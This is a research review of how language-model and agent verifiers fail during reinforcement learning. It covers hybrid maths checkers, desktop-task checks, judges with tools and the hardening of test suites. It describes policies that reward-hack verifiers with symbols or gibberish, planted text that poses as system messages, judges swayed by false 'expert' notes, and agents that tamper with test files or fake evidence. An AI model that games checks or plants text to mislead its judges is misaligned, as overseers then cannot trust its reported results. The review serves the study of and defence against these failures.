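Suppose half of 1,000 responses are correct, and the rule accepts 94% of the correct ones and none of the others. The rule passes 470 responses and sends 530 to the model, of which only 30 are correct. On DeepscaleR, a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters recognised half of the correct answers that the rule had rejected, and 70% of the answers it accepted were right. At those rates, the model would accept 15 more correct answers and about six wrong ones. Recall would rise from 94% to 97%, and the false positive rate from zero to 1.3%.

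The model can't lower recall, because it only judges answers the rule has rejected. But the rule doesn't prevent the model's false positives. It passes nearly every wrong answer on to the model, so the whole system has nearly the same false positive rate as the model. Requiring a panel of judges to accept unanimously has the opposite effect, since each added judge can only turn acceptances into rejections.

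The table shows results from the fixed test on Skywork-OR1, the hardest of the four mathematics collections for the checkers. Each cell gives precision, then recall. Math-Verify alone had 98.8% precision and 87.7% recall.

| Model | Model alone | Math-Verify, then the model |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 1.5B, not trained as a verifier | 94.8%, 72.1% | 95.4%, 90.3% |
| The same model, fine-tuned as a verifier | 95.5%, 86.7% | 95.9%, 93.3% |
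| xVerify-3B | 98.9%, 92.5% | 98.9%, 95.8% |
| General-Verifier | 98.0%, 95.8% | 98.0%, 97.6% |

The rule helped the untrained DeepSeek model most. Alone, this model rejected more than a quarter of the correct answers. The researchers observed that small models tend to overthink easy cases, and the rule settles most of those before they reach the model.

These differences are based on few responses. If the four models wrote equal shares, each cell covers 500 responses, of which Math-Verify wrongly rejected at most about 60.

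### A more accurate verifier that the policy exploited

The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using Math-Verify either alone or followed by a model. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, except in the last row, which shows accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. "Another model" means the untrained DeepSeek model in the first row and General-Verifier in the other two.

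| Training questions | Before training | Rule alone | Rule, then another model | Rule, then the fine-tuned verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepscaleR | 41.0 | 55.0 | 57.3 | 55.6 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 41.0 | 58.7 | 60.6 | 55.5 |
| WebInstruct-Verified | 36.4 | 41.4 | 45.0 | 35.9 |

On DeepscaleR, adding the untrained model raised the score by 2.3 points and training time by 25.7%. On the fixed test, fine-tuning raised this model's average recall on answers that the rule had rejected from 49% to 62%, and its precision from 68% to 73%. But the fine-tuned version produced worse policies when it was part of the reward, and on WebInstruct-Verified the policy ended slightly below its starting point. The mathematics scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they don't show how badly the run on DeepscaleR ended.

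GPT-4o marked responses to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint to track true accuracy. With the fine-tuned verifier on DeepscaleR, GPT-4o's marks and the training reward stayed close for about 450 steps. The reward then jumped, while GPT-4o's marks eventually fell steeply. The two diverged at about step 400 on Skywork-OR1 and step 200 on WebInstruct-Verified.

The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol or a long string of gibberish. In one case, the reference answer was 0.3 and the policy output only an opening curly bracket. In its written reasoning, the verifier interpreted the bracket as a set containing 0.3 and equated that set with the number, then accepted the answer.

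A long training run without problems is weak evidence that a verifier is safe. Each step used 1,024 questions with eight responses each, so the policy had written about 3.7 million responses before its reward diverged from GPT-4o's marks.

General-Verifier showed no such separation on Skywork-OR1, although all five policies trained against it in *AdvJudge-Zero* collapsed. Those policies were much smaller, so they probably got less reward from solving problems correctly.

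Other experiments with hybrids had mixed results. Gupta and Joshi report a gain of 2.6 to 2.8 points from TinyV, a small model that rechecks answers the rule rejects. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) also used TinyV, but rechecked only a random sample of rejections. For three of four starting models, the resulting policies scored 1.5 to 1.8 points lower than those trained with the rule alone. With sampling, the same correct answer may be rewarded one time and not another.

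### Verifiers that write and verifiers that only classify

The fine-tuned verifier's written reasoning led it to accept a bracket as a correct answer. Other verifiers, such as xVerify, give a verdict without writing out reasoning first. The researchers compared both types on 471 problems, using 13 kinds of planted answer, including symbols, gibberish, claims that the answer was correct, and text made to look like a system message. The table shows how often each verifier accepted the planted answers.

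| Verifier | Writes reasoning first | Average of 13 kinds | Worst kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify-0.5B | No | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| xVerify-3B | No | 0.4% | 1.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Yes | 1.2% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| General-Verifier | Yes | 7.7% | 28.5% |
| DeepSeek 1.5B | Yes | 12.3% | 25.5% |
| DeepSeek 1.5B, fine-tuned as a verifier | Yes | 18.8% | 35.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Yes | 22.8% | 61.6% |

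The researchers offer two explanations. The first is that planted text can steer a verifier's chain of reasoning before it reaches a verdict, and a verifier that only classifies has no such chain. The second is that training on verdicts alone may teach a model to ignore superficial features of an answer.

The comparison can't separate these explanations, because the xVerify models also differ from the others in their training data. A direct verdict alone does not protect a judge. When Zhao and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B reply YES or NO without reasoning, it accepted two thirds of their empty phrases. In the present test, with a different prompt that asked for reasoning, it accepted only 0.4% of empty symbols. Master-RM also replies directly but resists such phrases, which suggests that its training matters more than the format of its verdict.

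The fixed test was also a poor guide to which verifier a policy would exploit. The untrained DeepSeek model accepted gibberish about twice as often as its fine-tuned version (20.8% against 10.6%), but in training the policy exploited only the fine-tuned version. The researchers suspect that their policy was too weak to find the untrained model's faults.

They did train one policy with xVerify-3B behind the rule. Over 550 steps, the training reward never exceeded GPT-4o's marks by more than 0.004. Accuracy on AIME 2024 reached 21.7%, compared with 20.4% for the best earlier run on the same training questions. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so the two policies were about equally good. xVerify's advantage over a rule may also be modest. Gupta and Joshi cite the xVerify developers' finding that the model was far more accurate than Math-Verify on fixed responses but improved the trained policy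 by only 0.8 points.

The researchers advise using a rule alone when it has both high precision and high recall, and a hybrid of rule and model when no rule is good enough. For the hybrid, they prefer a model that only classifies.

### How widely error rates vary

Rules mostly err by rejecting correct answers, and Gupta and Joshi found that language-model verifiers mostly err by accepting wrong ones, though there are exceptions. The first two rows of the table come from their survey, which takes the figures from Cai and colleagues. The other rows come from *Noise-corrected GRPO* by El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), who turned reward models into pass-or-fail verifiers by setting a threshold on their scores. The last column is J, which is recall minus the false positive rate.

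| Verifier | Task | False positives | False negatives | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language-model verifier | MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM | GSM8K | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | GSM8K | 21.6% | 32.4% | 0.46 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | APPS (programming) | 53% | 23.3% | 0.24 |

AceMath's low false positive rate may not hold in training. El Mansouri and colleagues made their wrong answers by changing numbers in correct ones, and a policy's own mistakes may be harder to spot.

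Some published figures can be mistaken for false negative rates, which measure the share of correct answers that a checker rejects. For example, TinyV reports that 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct, which is a share of rejections. That share depends on how many of all the responses were correct. If a rule rejects 6% of correct answers and every wrong one, the share is 35% when 90% of responses are correct, but only 6% when half are.

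### Which error does more harm

In the simplest theory, the two errors do equal harm. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed GRPO with errors that depend only on whether a response is correct. If p is the share of wrong responses to a prompt, then

rate of change of p = −η × (J ÷ σ) × p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is positive, wrong responses die out, and errors only slow this down. A J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps needed. If J is zero the policy learns nothing, and if J is negative wrong responses take over.

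Policies can tolerate a lot of random error. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards for 40% of the questions flipped, compared with 75.9% without flips. However, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were flipped. El Mansouri and colleagues proved that random errors lower the final accuracy when training includes a KL penalty, so extra training can't always make up for them.

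The equal weighting also fails in experiments. Rad and colleagues trained policies on programming tasks with J fixed at 0.3. Gupta and Joshi report final scores of 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives. The score without errors was 20.8.

A possible reason is that σ in the formula depends on which error rate is higher. A verifier with 10% false positives and 60% false negatives has a J of 0.3, and so does one with these rates swapped. The table shows J ÷ σ, which is the average advantage of correct responses minus that of wrong ones.

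| Share of responses that are correct | Mostly false negatives | Mostly false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| 90% | 0.62 | 0.89 |

False positives thus slow learning more on problems the policy usually fails, and false negatives slow it more on problems the policy usually solves. The policies in the programming experiment failed most tasks and, as expected, false positives harmed their training more than false negatives did.

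Two reward models in *Noise-corrected GRPO* provide contrary evidence. AceMath-7B-RM has far fewer false positives than Llama3.1-8B-ORM and a higher J, but it trained worse policies. One policy reached 52.5% on GSM8K with AceMath and 64.0% with Llama3.1-8B-ORM, and a second reached 70.9% and 72.6%. AceMath's many false negatives may have done more harm than the other model's false positives. But by the formula, AceMath should do better at every level of policy accuracy, so the two measured rates can't explain the result by themselves. AceMath's errors may be systematic, or its error rates may be different on the policies' own responses.

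Cai and colleagues found the reverse when they compared a rule with a language-model judge as the only source of reward. Training with the rule produced better policies from all four starting models, by 1.2 to 11.5 points. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of false positives, because the judge may have been less accurate overall.

False negatives and false positives differ most when a policy can learn to trigger them. A false negative gives a correct response the same negative advantage as a wrong one, so the policy learns to avoid whatever form the checker rejects. This can be harmless. Gupta and Joshi describe policies that learned to put answers in the box that Math-Verify expects, and others that switched to Chinese because a checker rejected answers in English. A false positive that the policy can trigger rewards it for abandoning the task. On WebInstruct-Verified, the policy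 improved by five points even though Math-Verify rejected more than half of all correct answers, but it did not improve when the exploitable verifier was added.

If the error rates are known, developers can adjust training for them. Cai and colleagues estimate the rule's false negative rate f by having TinyV recheck a sample of rejections. Each accepted response gets a weight of f and each rejected one a weight of f − 1. If f is 10%, these weights are +0.1 and −0.9. The rule accepts 90% of correct responses and rejects 10%, so their average weight is zero, while wrong responses get −0.9. Policies trained this way scored 1.4 to 2.4 points higher than those trained with the rule alone.

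El Mansouri and colleagues rescale the reward instead:

corrected reward = (reward − false positive rate) ÷ J

This raised the accuracy of the first AceMath policy from 52.5% to 59.2%. The version of GRPO used there measures each reward relative to the group's average, so the subtraction cancels out, leaving a reward signal 1.7 times as strong relative to the KL penalty. Neither correction identifies which acceptances were wrong, and Gupta and Joshi found no test of either correction against false positives that a policy can learn to trigger.

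## Checking the application itself (OpenComputer and VeriCUA)

Tasks for software agents rarely come with a reference answer like those in mathematics. But an agent that edits a spreadsheet or changes a setting leaves a result in the application, and a verifier can inspect that result instead of relying on a record of the run. Two systems from 2026 do this. OpenComputer runs checks written in code for each task, while VeriCUA has a second agent inspect the application.

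### Checks written in code for each task

In *OpenComputer*, Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) built 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop applications, from browsers and office programs to music software. An AI agent first writes a checking module for each application, with about 18 commands on average. Each command reads one part of the application's state through a reliable channel, such as a browser's debugging interface, a settings database or a saved file. The agent tests the commands on the running application, with cases that should pass and cases that should fail, and repairs any commands that don't work.

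The system then proposes tasks that a real user might want done. It keeps the tasks if code can check their outcomes, and adds commands where necessary. Each task has about seven checks. If the task is to create three nested collections in Zotero, a reference manager, the checks confirm that each collection exists and is nested correctly. A run succeeds only if every check passes.

Wei and colleagues compared the checks with a judge model on 120 completed runs that people had also marked. The judge used the same checklist. It read the agent's reasoning and actions, picked the steps likely to contain evidence for each item, and marked the item from the screenshots of those steps. It could request more screenshots.

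| Agreement with people | Checks in code | Judge model |
|---|---|---|
| Whole runs | 113 of 120 (94%) | 95 of 120 (79%) |
| Single items | 97.3% | 92.2% |

The gap is wider for whole runs because a single wrong mark can change the verdict on a run with seven items.

The code did better mainly because it could read state that screenshots show poorly or not at all. In one run, the agent had to type "alpha" and "beta" into two neighbouring cells but typed both words into one. The spreadsheet looked almost right in the screenshot, but the workbook file showed which cell held which text. In another run, the signs of failure were an error line in a terminal and a missing output file. A screenshot shows only part of a terminal's history, but code can check whether the output file exists.

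### Where the code errs, and what it costs

Wei and colleagues don't split the disagreements into false positives and false negatives. To illustrate the judge's weaknesses, they give examples of failures that look like successes, which would produce false positives. The one checker error they describe in detail is a false negative. An agent had correctly tagged and rated three pictures in darktable, a photo program, but the checker looked for the tags in a database file where darktable no longer keeps them. The query failed, and the checker counted four of the ten conditions as unmet.

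Code can also accept failed work if its checks are incomplete. One task asks for a piano piece arranged for four instruments, with specified notes for the viola and cello. The checks the paper lists count the parts, notes and markings but don't compare the pitches, so an arrangement with wrong notes could pass. The system also tries to save the agent's work before running the checks. This avoids some false negatives but could hide an agent's failure to save when told to.

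To find faulty checkers, Wei and colleagues ran an agent on 450 fairly easy tasks and compared the checking code's verdicts with those of a judge model. The two disagreed on at least one item in 159 runs, and the researchers attributed the disagreement to the checker in 76 of them. An automated procedure then rewrote the checking code, without changing the run or the task, and fixed 68 of the 76 cases within three rounds. The code's agreement with people on the 120 runs rose from 85.2% to 94.1%. These repairs therefore account for more than half of the code's lead over the judge.

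The procedure can't find an error that the judge and the checker share, and it could weaken a correct check by attributing the judge's mistake to the checker. The rise in agreement with people suggests that the second problem was uncommon.

The paper gives no figures for the money or working hours the method requires. Once written, a check takes few computing resources to run, but each application needs its own module, and an update can break it, as darktable's change of database did. The method also needs access to the application's internal state, which a developer won't usually have for someone else's website. Code can't check some conditions at all. For example, it may not be able to tell whether an arrow in a diagram visibly connects two boxes. Wei and colleagues excluded 17 tasks with such conditions, so their comparison covers only tasks that code can check.

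### Judges that can look for themselves

A judge with tools needs no checker written in advance. It decides what to inspect after the run, then queries a database, opens a file or clicks through the application. In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much this helps on 516 trajectories from web research, file and database work, and office programs. For the file, database and office tasks, they replayed the agent's actions to rebuild the final state so that the judge could explore it.

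Tools raised the F1 score of GPT-5 mini from 59.0 to 72.4 and of DeepSeek-V3.2 from 64.5 to 77.3. The best judge without tools, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 75.1. GPT-5 mini gained 31 points on presentations but only 2 on databases. More reasoning didn't reliably help, while allowing more interaction steps did. F1 scores alone don't show how much of the gain came from rejecting more failures. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) also reports uneven gains from judges with tools on tests of preference between responses.

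*ProRe* (Dai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) divides the checking between two models. GPT-4o turns the user's request into an inspection task, and an agent trained to use phone apps carries it out. If the user asked for two photos, the inspecting agent opens the gallery and reports any new photos. GPT-4o then compares this report with a summary of the original run and judges whether the run succeeded. Its verdicts were 93.7% accurate on average across more than 3,000 runs.

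This division works partly because inspection is easier than the original task. On three phone benchmarks, the same agent completed 64% to 67% of inspection tasks but 28% to 54% of the original ones, and inspections took about half as many steps. About a third of inspections still failed, so GPT-4o often had to rely on the record of the run.

Dai and colleagues also analysed what happens when an agent retries a task until the verifier accepts. If the agent succeeds with probability a on each try, and the verifier is right with probability c on successes and failures alike, then the final success rate after many tries approaches

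ac ÷ (ac + (1 − a)(1 − c))

The final success rate is the verifier's precision, the share of the attempts it accepts that actually succeeded. For an agent that succeeds 30% of the time, a verifier with 80% accuracy gives a final success rate of 63%, and one with 93.7% accuracy gives 86%.

### Learning what to check and when to stop

In *VeriCUA*, the judge learns when inspecting the live application is worthwhile. It receives the task, the list of the agent's actions and the latest screenshots, and writes three to five conditions for success. It marks each one satisfied, violated or unresolved. The verdict is success if all are satisfied and failure if any is violated. Otherwise, a separate agent, called the probe, tries to settle the unresolved conditions in the application. The probe returns updated marks and selected screenshots, and the judge decides again. The judge can use the probe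 twice, for up to 15 steps each time.

How the judge words a condition affects what the probe finds. In one task, the agent had to disable a presentation program's Presenter Console, and the screenshots didn't show the setting. An untrained judge's condition covered only whether the console was disabled, and the probe searched for nine steps without finding the setting. The trained judge's condition also named the menu containing the setting, and the probe needed two steps.

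The training has two stages. The judge first imitates about 1,270 verifications by Kimi K2.6, a larger model, all of which had reached the right verdict. Reinforcement learning on 280 desktop tasks follows, with the benchmark's own coded checks as the reference. The judge earns these rewards:

| Verdict | Without the probe | With the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| Wrong | −0.7 | −0.3 |
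| None, or unusable | −1.0 | −1.0 |

If an immediate verdict is right with probability c, and a verdict after probing with probability d, the expected rewards are

immediate verdict: 1.7c − 0.7

verdict after probing: d − 0.3

When c is 0.6, probing is worthwhile if d is above 0.62. When c is above 0.82, it is never worthwhile, even if it would always lead to the right verdict. The schedule saves computation, but it gives the judge no incentive to inspect a run that already looks convincing. As with abstaining judges, a manipulation that makes the judge confident would escape the second check.

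The table shows how often several judges agreed with the benchmarks' coded checks, in percent. All of them could use a probe.

| Judge | Desktop (414 runs) | Mobile (100) | Web (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 81.9 | 64.0 | 58.5 |
| Kimi K2.6, prompted | 75.9 | 74.0 | 59.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, prompted | 73.7 | 73.5 | 61.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, trained | 82.0 | 77.5 | 62.8 |

After training, a 4-billion-parameter model matched GPT-5.4 on desktop tasks. Its training included no mobile or web tasks, and its small lead on the web runs could be due to chance. Inspection clearly helped on desktop tasks, where the trained judge's agreement fell to 74.1% without the probe. These figures are lower than ProRe's, but the tasks differ and *VeriCUA* doesn't test ProRe.

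### Rewards from the trained judge

The researchers then trained Qwen3-VL-4B as a policy on 206 desktop tasks, with rewards from three different judges. The table shows how many tasks each policy solved at least once in four tries, calculated from the reported percentages. The other 74 tasks involve several applications and were not used in training.

| Source of reward | Training tasks (206) | New tasks (74) | All (280) |
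|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 110 | 13 | 123 |
| ZeroGUI's repeated votes | 112 | 15 | 127 |
| Untrained judge with probe | 113 | 15 | 128 |
| Trained judge with probe | 115 | 17 | 132 |

The trained judge beat the untrained one by only four tasks, which could easily be chance. *VeriCUA* reports no policy trained on the coded checks themselves, so it is unclear how much worse a policy performs when it is trained with a judge instead.

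During this training, the trained judge agreed with the coded checks on 81.4% of attempts, compared with 77.8% for the untrained judge. Its false negative rate was 4.6%, down from 10.0%. The paper doesn't report a false positive rate, but the other figures imply that roughly 14% to 18% of all attempts were failures that the trained judge accepted. If half of the attempts failed, its false positive rate was about 30%. For the untrained judge, accepted failures were between 10% and 20% of attempts. Training clearly made the judge reject fewer successes, but it may not have made it accept fewer failures.

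The judge also used the probe in only 4.3% of training attempts, so about 96% of the rewards were based only on the action list and screenshots. In the fixed desktop test, the probe raised agreement by 7.9 points, so the judge must have used it in at least 7.9% of cases. Either the training attempts were easier to judge without the probe, or the judge was too confident about them.

### When inspection changes the evidence

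A probe works in the application as the agent left it, so its clicks can change the state it is meant to inspect. It might save a file the agent left unsaved, turning a failure into a success, or close a window and lose the agent's work. The probe's instructions forbid saving, editing and deleting. The researchers also recorded the correct outcome before any probing, so the probe couldn't corrupt the labels. But they didn't measure how often it changed the application. A second round of probing also starts from whatever state the first one left.

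Working on a copy would avoid this. Dai and colleagues can replay the agent's recorded actions on several simulated phones and inspect each one separately. But a replay may not reproduce the original state. For its fixed tests, VeriCUA kept only runs that gave the same outcome in six replays and ended with similar screens. This made the comparison fair, but it also removed the unstable runs, which may be the hardest to verify in practice. A coded check that only reads a file or database carries less of this risk.

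### A judge that overrules its own evidence

Access to decisive evidence doesn't guarantee that a judge will follow it. *Grounded but Not Immune* tested four judges that could run code, query databases and inspect files, on about 980 runs from five datasets. Each judge first gave three verdicts per run, and the majority verdict counted. It then judged the run three more times with a false claim added to its instructions, without evidence, that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and reached the opposite verdict to its own.

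In one run, an agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. The judge evaluated the run with and without a note saying that the agent had failed. Without the note, it found all 200 records and passed the run with 99% confidence. With the note, it ran much the same queries and found the same records. It acknowledged that the evidence strongly indicated success, but wrote "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence" and failed the run.

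The table shows how many correct verdicts the notes reversed, calculated from the published counts. The last column gives each judge's accuracy if it received a note only when its own verdict was right.

| Judge | Accuracy without notes | Correct verdicts reversed | Accuracy with misleading notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 38% | 47.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 11% | 66.8% |
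| Qwen3-235B | 72.1% | 24% | 54.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.5% | 28% | 50.5% |

The most accurate judge became the least accurate. Sonnet's advantage may be partly due to the data, since Sonnet had produced the runs in two of the five datasets. A few reversals are probably due to chance, because a judge's majority verdict can change between two sets of three verdicts even without a note.

A note claiming failure caused false negatives, and a note claiming success caused false positives. The table shows the share of correct verdicts that each kind of note reversed.

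| Dataset | Successes rejected after a note claiming failure | Failures accepted after a note claiming success |
|---|---|---|
| Databases | 61% | 34% |
| Files | 50% | 18% |
| Web research | 53% | 14% |
| Terminal tasks | 28% | 5% |
| Code repairs | 21% | 36% |

On four of the five datasets, judges were more easily persuaded to reject good work than to accept bad work. A policy in training would benefit only when a judge accepts bad work, an error that is less frequent but still common on some datasets.

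A policy also can't write in the judge's instructions. In a related test, Sonnet listed the kinds of error in failed runs, and a note claimed that every kind was present. Sonnet added 77% of the kinds it had not already listed when the note was in its instructions, and 43% when the note was in a message from the agent under review. This test measured invented faults rather than invented successes, but it suggests that an agent's own text can influence a judge with tools, just as narration alone has misled other judges.

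### Why looking harder didn't help

Three people compared what the judge did with and without the note in 97 of the reversals. In 73% of them, the judge had gathered similar evidence and reached the right conclusion, but then followed the note instead. In 18% it had searched less thoroughly, and in 9% it had invented a fact or a requirement.

The two Claude judges reversed their verdicts slightly more often on runs that they investigated for longer, while the two open-weight judges did so less often. Longer investigation may not have caused the Claude judges' extra reversals, since a judge whose evidence contradicts an expert may look further before changing its verdict.

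*Grounded but Not Immune* tested four remedies on Sonnet. Reversals were harmful if they changed a correct verdict to a wrong one, and helpful if they corrected a wrong verdict.

| Remedy | Harmful reversals | Helpful reversals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| One line warning that earlier reviews may be unreliable | 5% | 12% |
| Guidelines distilled from the judge's past runs | 8% | 13% |
| A checklist that requires evidence for each condition | 16% | 19% |
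| A second model pass that overturns unsupported failure verdicts | 16% | 29% |

The one-line warning worked best. The researchers regret the loss of helpful reversals, but the warning's benefit seems to outweigh it. For a judge that is right 75% of the time, notes that always contradict it would lower its accuracy by about 6 points without the warning and by less than 1 point with it. The researchers wrote the warning for this kind of note, so it would probably be less effective against other kinds. The second model pass can't prevent false positives because it reviews only verdicts of failure.

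The checklist helped little even though it made the judge cite evidence. A judge can cite the right evidence and still interpret it to fit the note. In a file-sorting task, a judge confirmed that the agent had moved all 21 files. After reading a note that claimed failure, it called some placements "debatable" and marked the requirement unmet.

### What binds a verdict to the evidence

The systems differ in which steps they leave to a model's discretion.

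| Step | OpenComputer | *VeriCUA* | Judges in *Grounded but Not Immune* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the conditions | A model, before the run | The judge, after the run | The judge, after the run |
| Reading the application's state | Code | The probe | The judge, with tools |
| Deciding whether a condition is met | Code | The probe, but the judge can overrule it | The judge |
| Reaching the verdict | All checks must pass | The judge, following a stated rule | The judge |

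Once OpenComputer's checks exist, no model interprets their results, so a planted note has no model to mislead. VeriCUA uses instructions to constrain its judge. The judge must keep its conditions unchanged after the first round, may overrule the probe only when a screenshot clearly contradicts it, and must not treat words such as "saved" in the action list as evidence. Nobody has tested whether these rules hold up against a planted note. The judge also writes its conditions after seeing what the agent did, so it may choose ones that suit the run. Rosset and colleagues observed this tendency in other judges.

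A program could at least compute the final verdict from the judge's marks. This would have stopped the judge in the database case from deferring to the expert at the last step, if it had marked the conditions according to its own query results. It would not have helped with the sorted files, where the note had already affected the marks. To prevent that, the judge could state in advance which query would settle a condition and what result would count as success. Code would then make the comparison. The judge could also reach its verdict before it sees any outside opinion. Zhou found that a similar order greatly reduced false positives in arithmetic, but none of the four remedies here included it.

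Scoring with code also has a drawback, because the code applies a mistaken check to every run. A person or model looking at darktable's screen could see the tags, but the checker kept reporting them as missing. Wei and colleagues therefore use a judge to look for faulty checks but compute the score only from the code. They did not train a policy on that score, so their results don't show whether a policy would learn to exploit the checks that remained incomplete.

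## Testing and repairing the checks (Gaia2 and hardened agent environments)

A check written in code is reliable only if it has been well tested and the agent can't interfere with it. Training a policy on the checks in Gaia2, a benchmark for software agents, exposed a fault in them.

### Comparing an agent's actions with a known solution

Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026), in *Gaia2*, gave agents tasks in a simulated smartphone with 12 apps, including email, a calendar and a taxi service. For each task, human annotators recorded the shortest sequence of changes that completes it. The verifier ignores actions that only read information, because an agent can look something up in many acceptable ways. It compares the remaining actions with the annotators' solution:

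1. The agent must have used the same tools the same number of times.
2. Fields with one right value, such as the ID of the email it is answering, must match exactly.
3. A judge model, Llama 3.3 70B, decides whether free text, such as the body of an email, is equivalent to the text in the solution.
4. Actions that depend on earlier ones must come after them, and timed actions must fall between 5 seconds early and 25 seconds late.

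A run succeeds only if every action in the solution has a match. An action has to satisfy both the exact checks and the judge, unlike in the hybrid checkers for mathematics, where a model can overturn a rule's rejection.

This makes the verifier strict. It fails an agent that adds a calendar event in the wrong place and then corrects the mistake, even though the calendar ends up right. It also fails an agent that sends the right message through the wrong chat app. The method therefore works only for tasks whose wording allows just one acceptable set of changes.

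### A policy that overwhelmed the judge

Froger and colleagues used an early version of this verifier as the reward in reinforcement learning, and the policy learned to exploit it on search tasks. Only the final message to the user counts in these tasks, so the verdict depends almost entirely on the judge. The policy filled its messages with increasingly complex code that contained no answer, and the judge accepted them.

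Froger and colleagues fixed this by having the judge model also check whether the message has a suitable style, whatever the task. In follow-up experiments this stopped the exploit, and they saw no further reward hacking. But a style check can only catch tricks that look odd. A fluent message with a wrong answer would pass it, so the judge's original check would have to catch the mistake.

### Testing the verifier itself

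Froger and colleagues tested the verifier on altered versions of the annotators' solutions, knowing in each case whether the altered solution was still correct. They checked that the verifier gave the expected verdict each time. For example, it should accept a reworded email but reject a reply to the wrong email. These tests are quick to run after every change to the verifier, but they cover only mistakes the developers have thought of, and real agents may make others.

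They therefore also labelled 450 real runs by hand. The table compares the verifier with a judge that received all the actions and criteria in one prompt.

| Verifier | Agreement with people | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone (Llama 3.3 70B) | 72% | 53% | 83% |
| Exact checks and judge (Llama 3.3 70B) | 98% | 99% | 95% |
| Exact checks and judge (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 96% | 98% | 89% |
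| Exact checks and judge (Claude Sonnet 3.7) | 96% | 98% | 89% |

These figures imply that about 31% of the runs succeeded, which would mean that the judge alone accepted about a third of the failed runs and the full verifier accepted fewer than 1%. Both used the same model, so the improvement came from giving the model less to decide. But the 450 runs came from ordinary agents, not from policies trained against the verifier.

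### Attacking tests in order to repair them

In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used models to look for faults that developers had not foreseen. In most of their tasks, an agent works on a computer by typing commands, and test scripts then inspect the result and give the reward.

The researchers first measured how common exploitable tests are. Three leading models tried to pass the tests for 1,860 tasks without doing the tasks or seeing the test scripts. A judge model confirmed at least one successful shortcut in 409 tasks, or 22%. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, a widely used benchmark, it confirmed shortcuts in 47 of 89 tasks. The researchers reviewed the first 49 tasks with a confirmed shortcut and found no mistakes by the judge.

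Some shortcuts involved tampering with programs or files that the tests rely on. Others involved faking the evidence a test checks for, or satisfying the wording of a check while ignoring the request behind it. Many tasks had several independent shortcuts, so closing one left others open.

The repair procedure relies on a weaker model, GPT-5.6-Luna for most tasks, and works as follows:

1. Software moves the tests to a separate sandbox that the agent can't change. It copies over only the files on a list of expected outputs.
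2. The weaker model reads the test code and makes up to three attempts to earn the full reward without doing the task. A judge model decides whether a rewarded attempt was a shortcut or a real solution.
3. A repairing model studies the shortcut and changes the tests, the list of outputs or the agent's workspace.
4. If the repair passes three checks that protect honest solutions, the attacker starts again on the repaired version. If it fails, the repairing model tries again with the reasons for the rejection.

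The loop runs for up to 15 rounds. Zeng and colleagues want the repaired tests to withstand agents stronger than the attacker, so they let the attacker read the test code to compensate. The estimated cost was $1.45 per task on Terminal Bench, excluding some calls to judges and reviewers.

### Protecting honest solutions

A repair could stop every shortcut by making the tests impossible to pass. To prevent this, a reviewing model rejects any repair that drops a real requirement or changes what counts as finishing the task. The system then replays all known honest solutions, which must still pass. Finally, a fresh agent attempts the task without seeing the tests or a reference solution.

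The last check matters because the known solutions may all share a feature that other valid solutions lack. In one task, an agent had to write a program that classifies images. A repair shortened the list of files to copy into the sandbox, and all 11 known solutions still passed. The fresh agent's solution failed because it needed a file that was no longer on the list, so the system rejected the repair. The repairing model then put the file back on the list and kept the new protection against shortcuts.

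Zeng and colleagues measured the effect of these three checks on 102 Terminal Bench tasks with Claude Opus 5, a stronger model that took no part in the repairs. When told to do the tasks honestly, it passed 93.1% of attempts before the repairs and 91.2% after them, but only 71.2% when the repairs were made without the checks. The tasks repaired without the checks also had the lowest rate of successful shortcuts. Removing a single check did much less harm, with the largest drop, to 87.6%, coming from leaving out the replays.

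### Shortcuts that remain

The table shows Claude Opus 5's results before and after the repairs, as percentages of its attempts. SETA is a collection of automatically generated command-line tasks, and in KernelBench the task is to write faster programs for graphics chips.

| Benchmark | Honest attempts passed | Shortcuts that worked, test code hidden | Shortcuts that worked, test code visible |
|---|---|---|---|
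| Terminal Bench (102 tasks) | 93.1 → 91.2 | 69.9 → 12.1 | 99.3 → 63.1 |
| SETA (155 tasks) | 95.3 → 90.3 | 90.1 → 35.1 | 98.9 → 74.2 |
| KernelBench (53 tasks) | 98.7 → 98.1 | 93.1 → 0 | 98.1 → 81.1 |

The repairs worked well against an agent that couldn't read the tests. In three attempts per task, Opus 5 found a shortcut in 295 of the 310 tasks before the repairs and in 96 after them. When it could read the test code, it found one in all 310 tasks before the repairs and in 254 after. A policy in training usually can't read the tests either, but it makes far more than three attempts, so the results with hidden tests may overstate how well the repairs would work in training.

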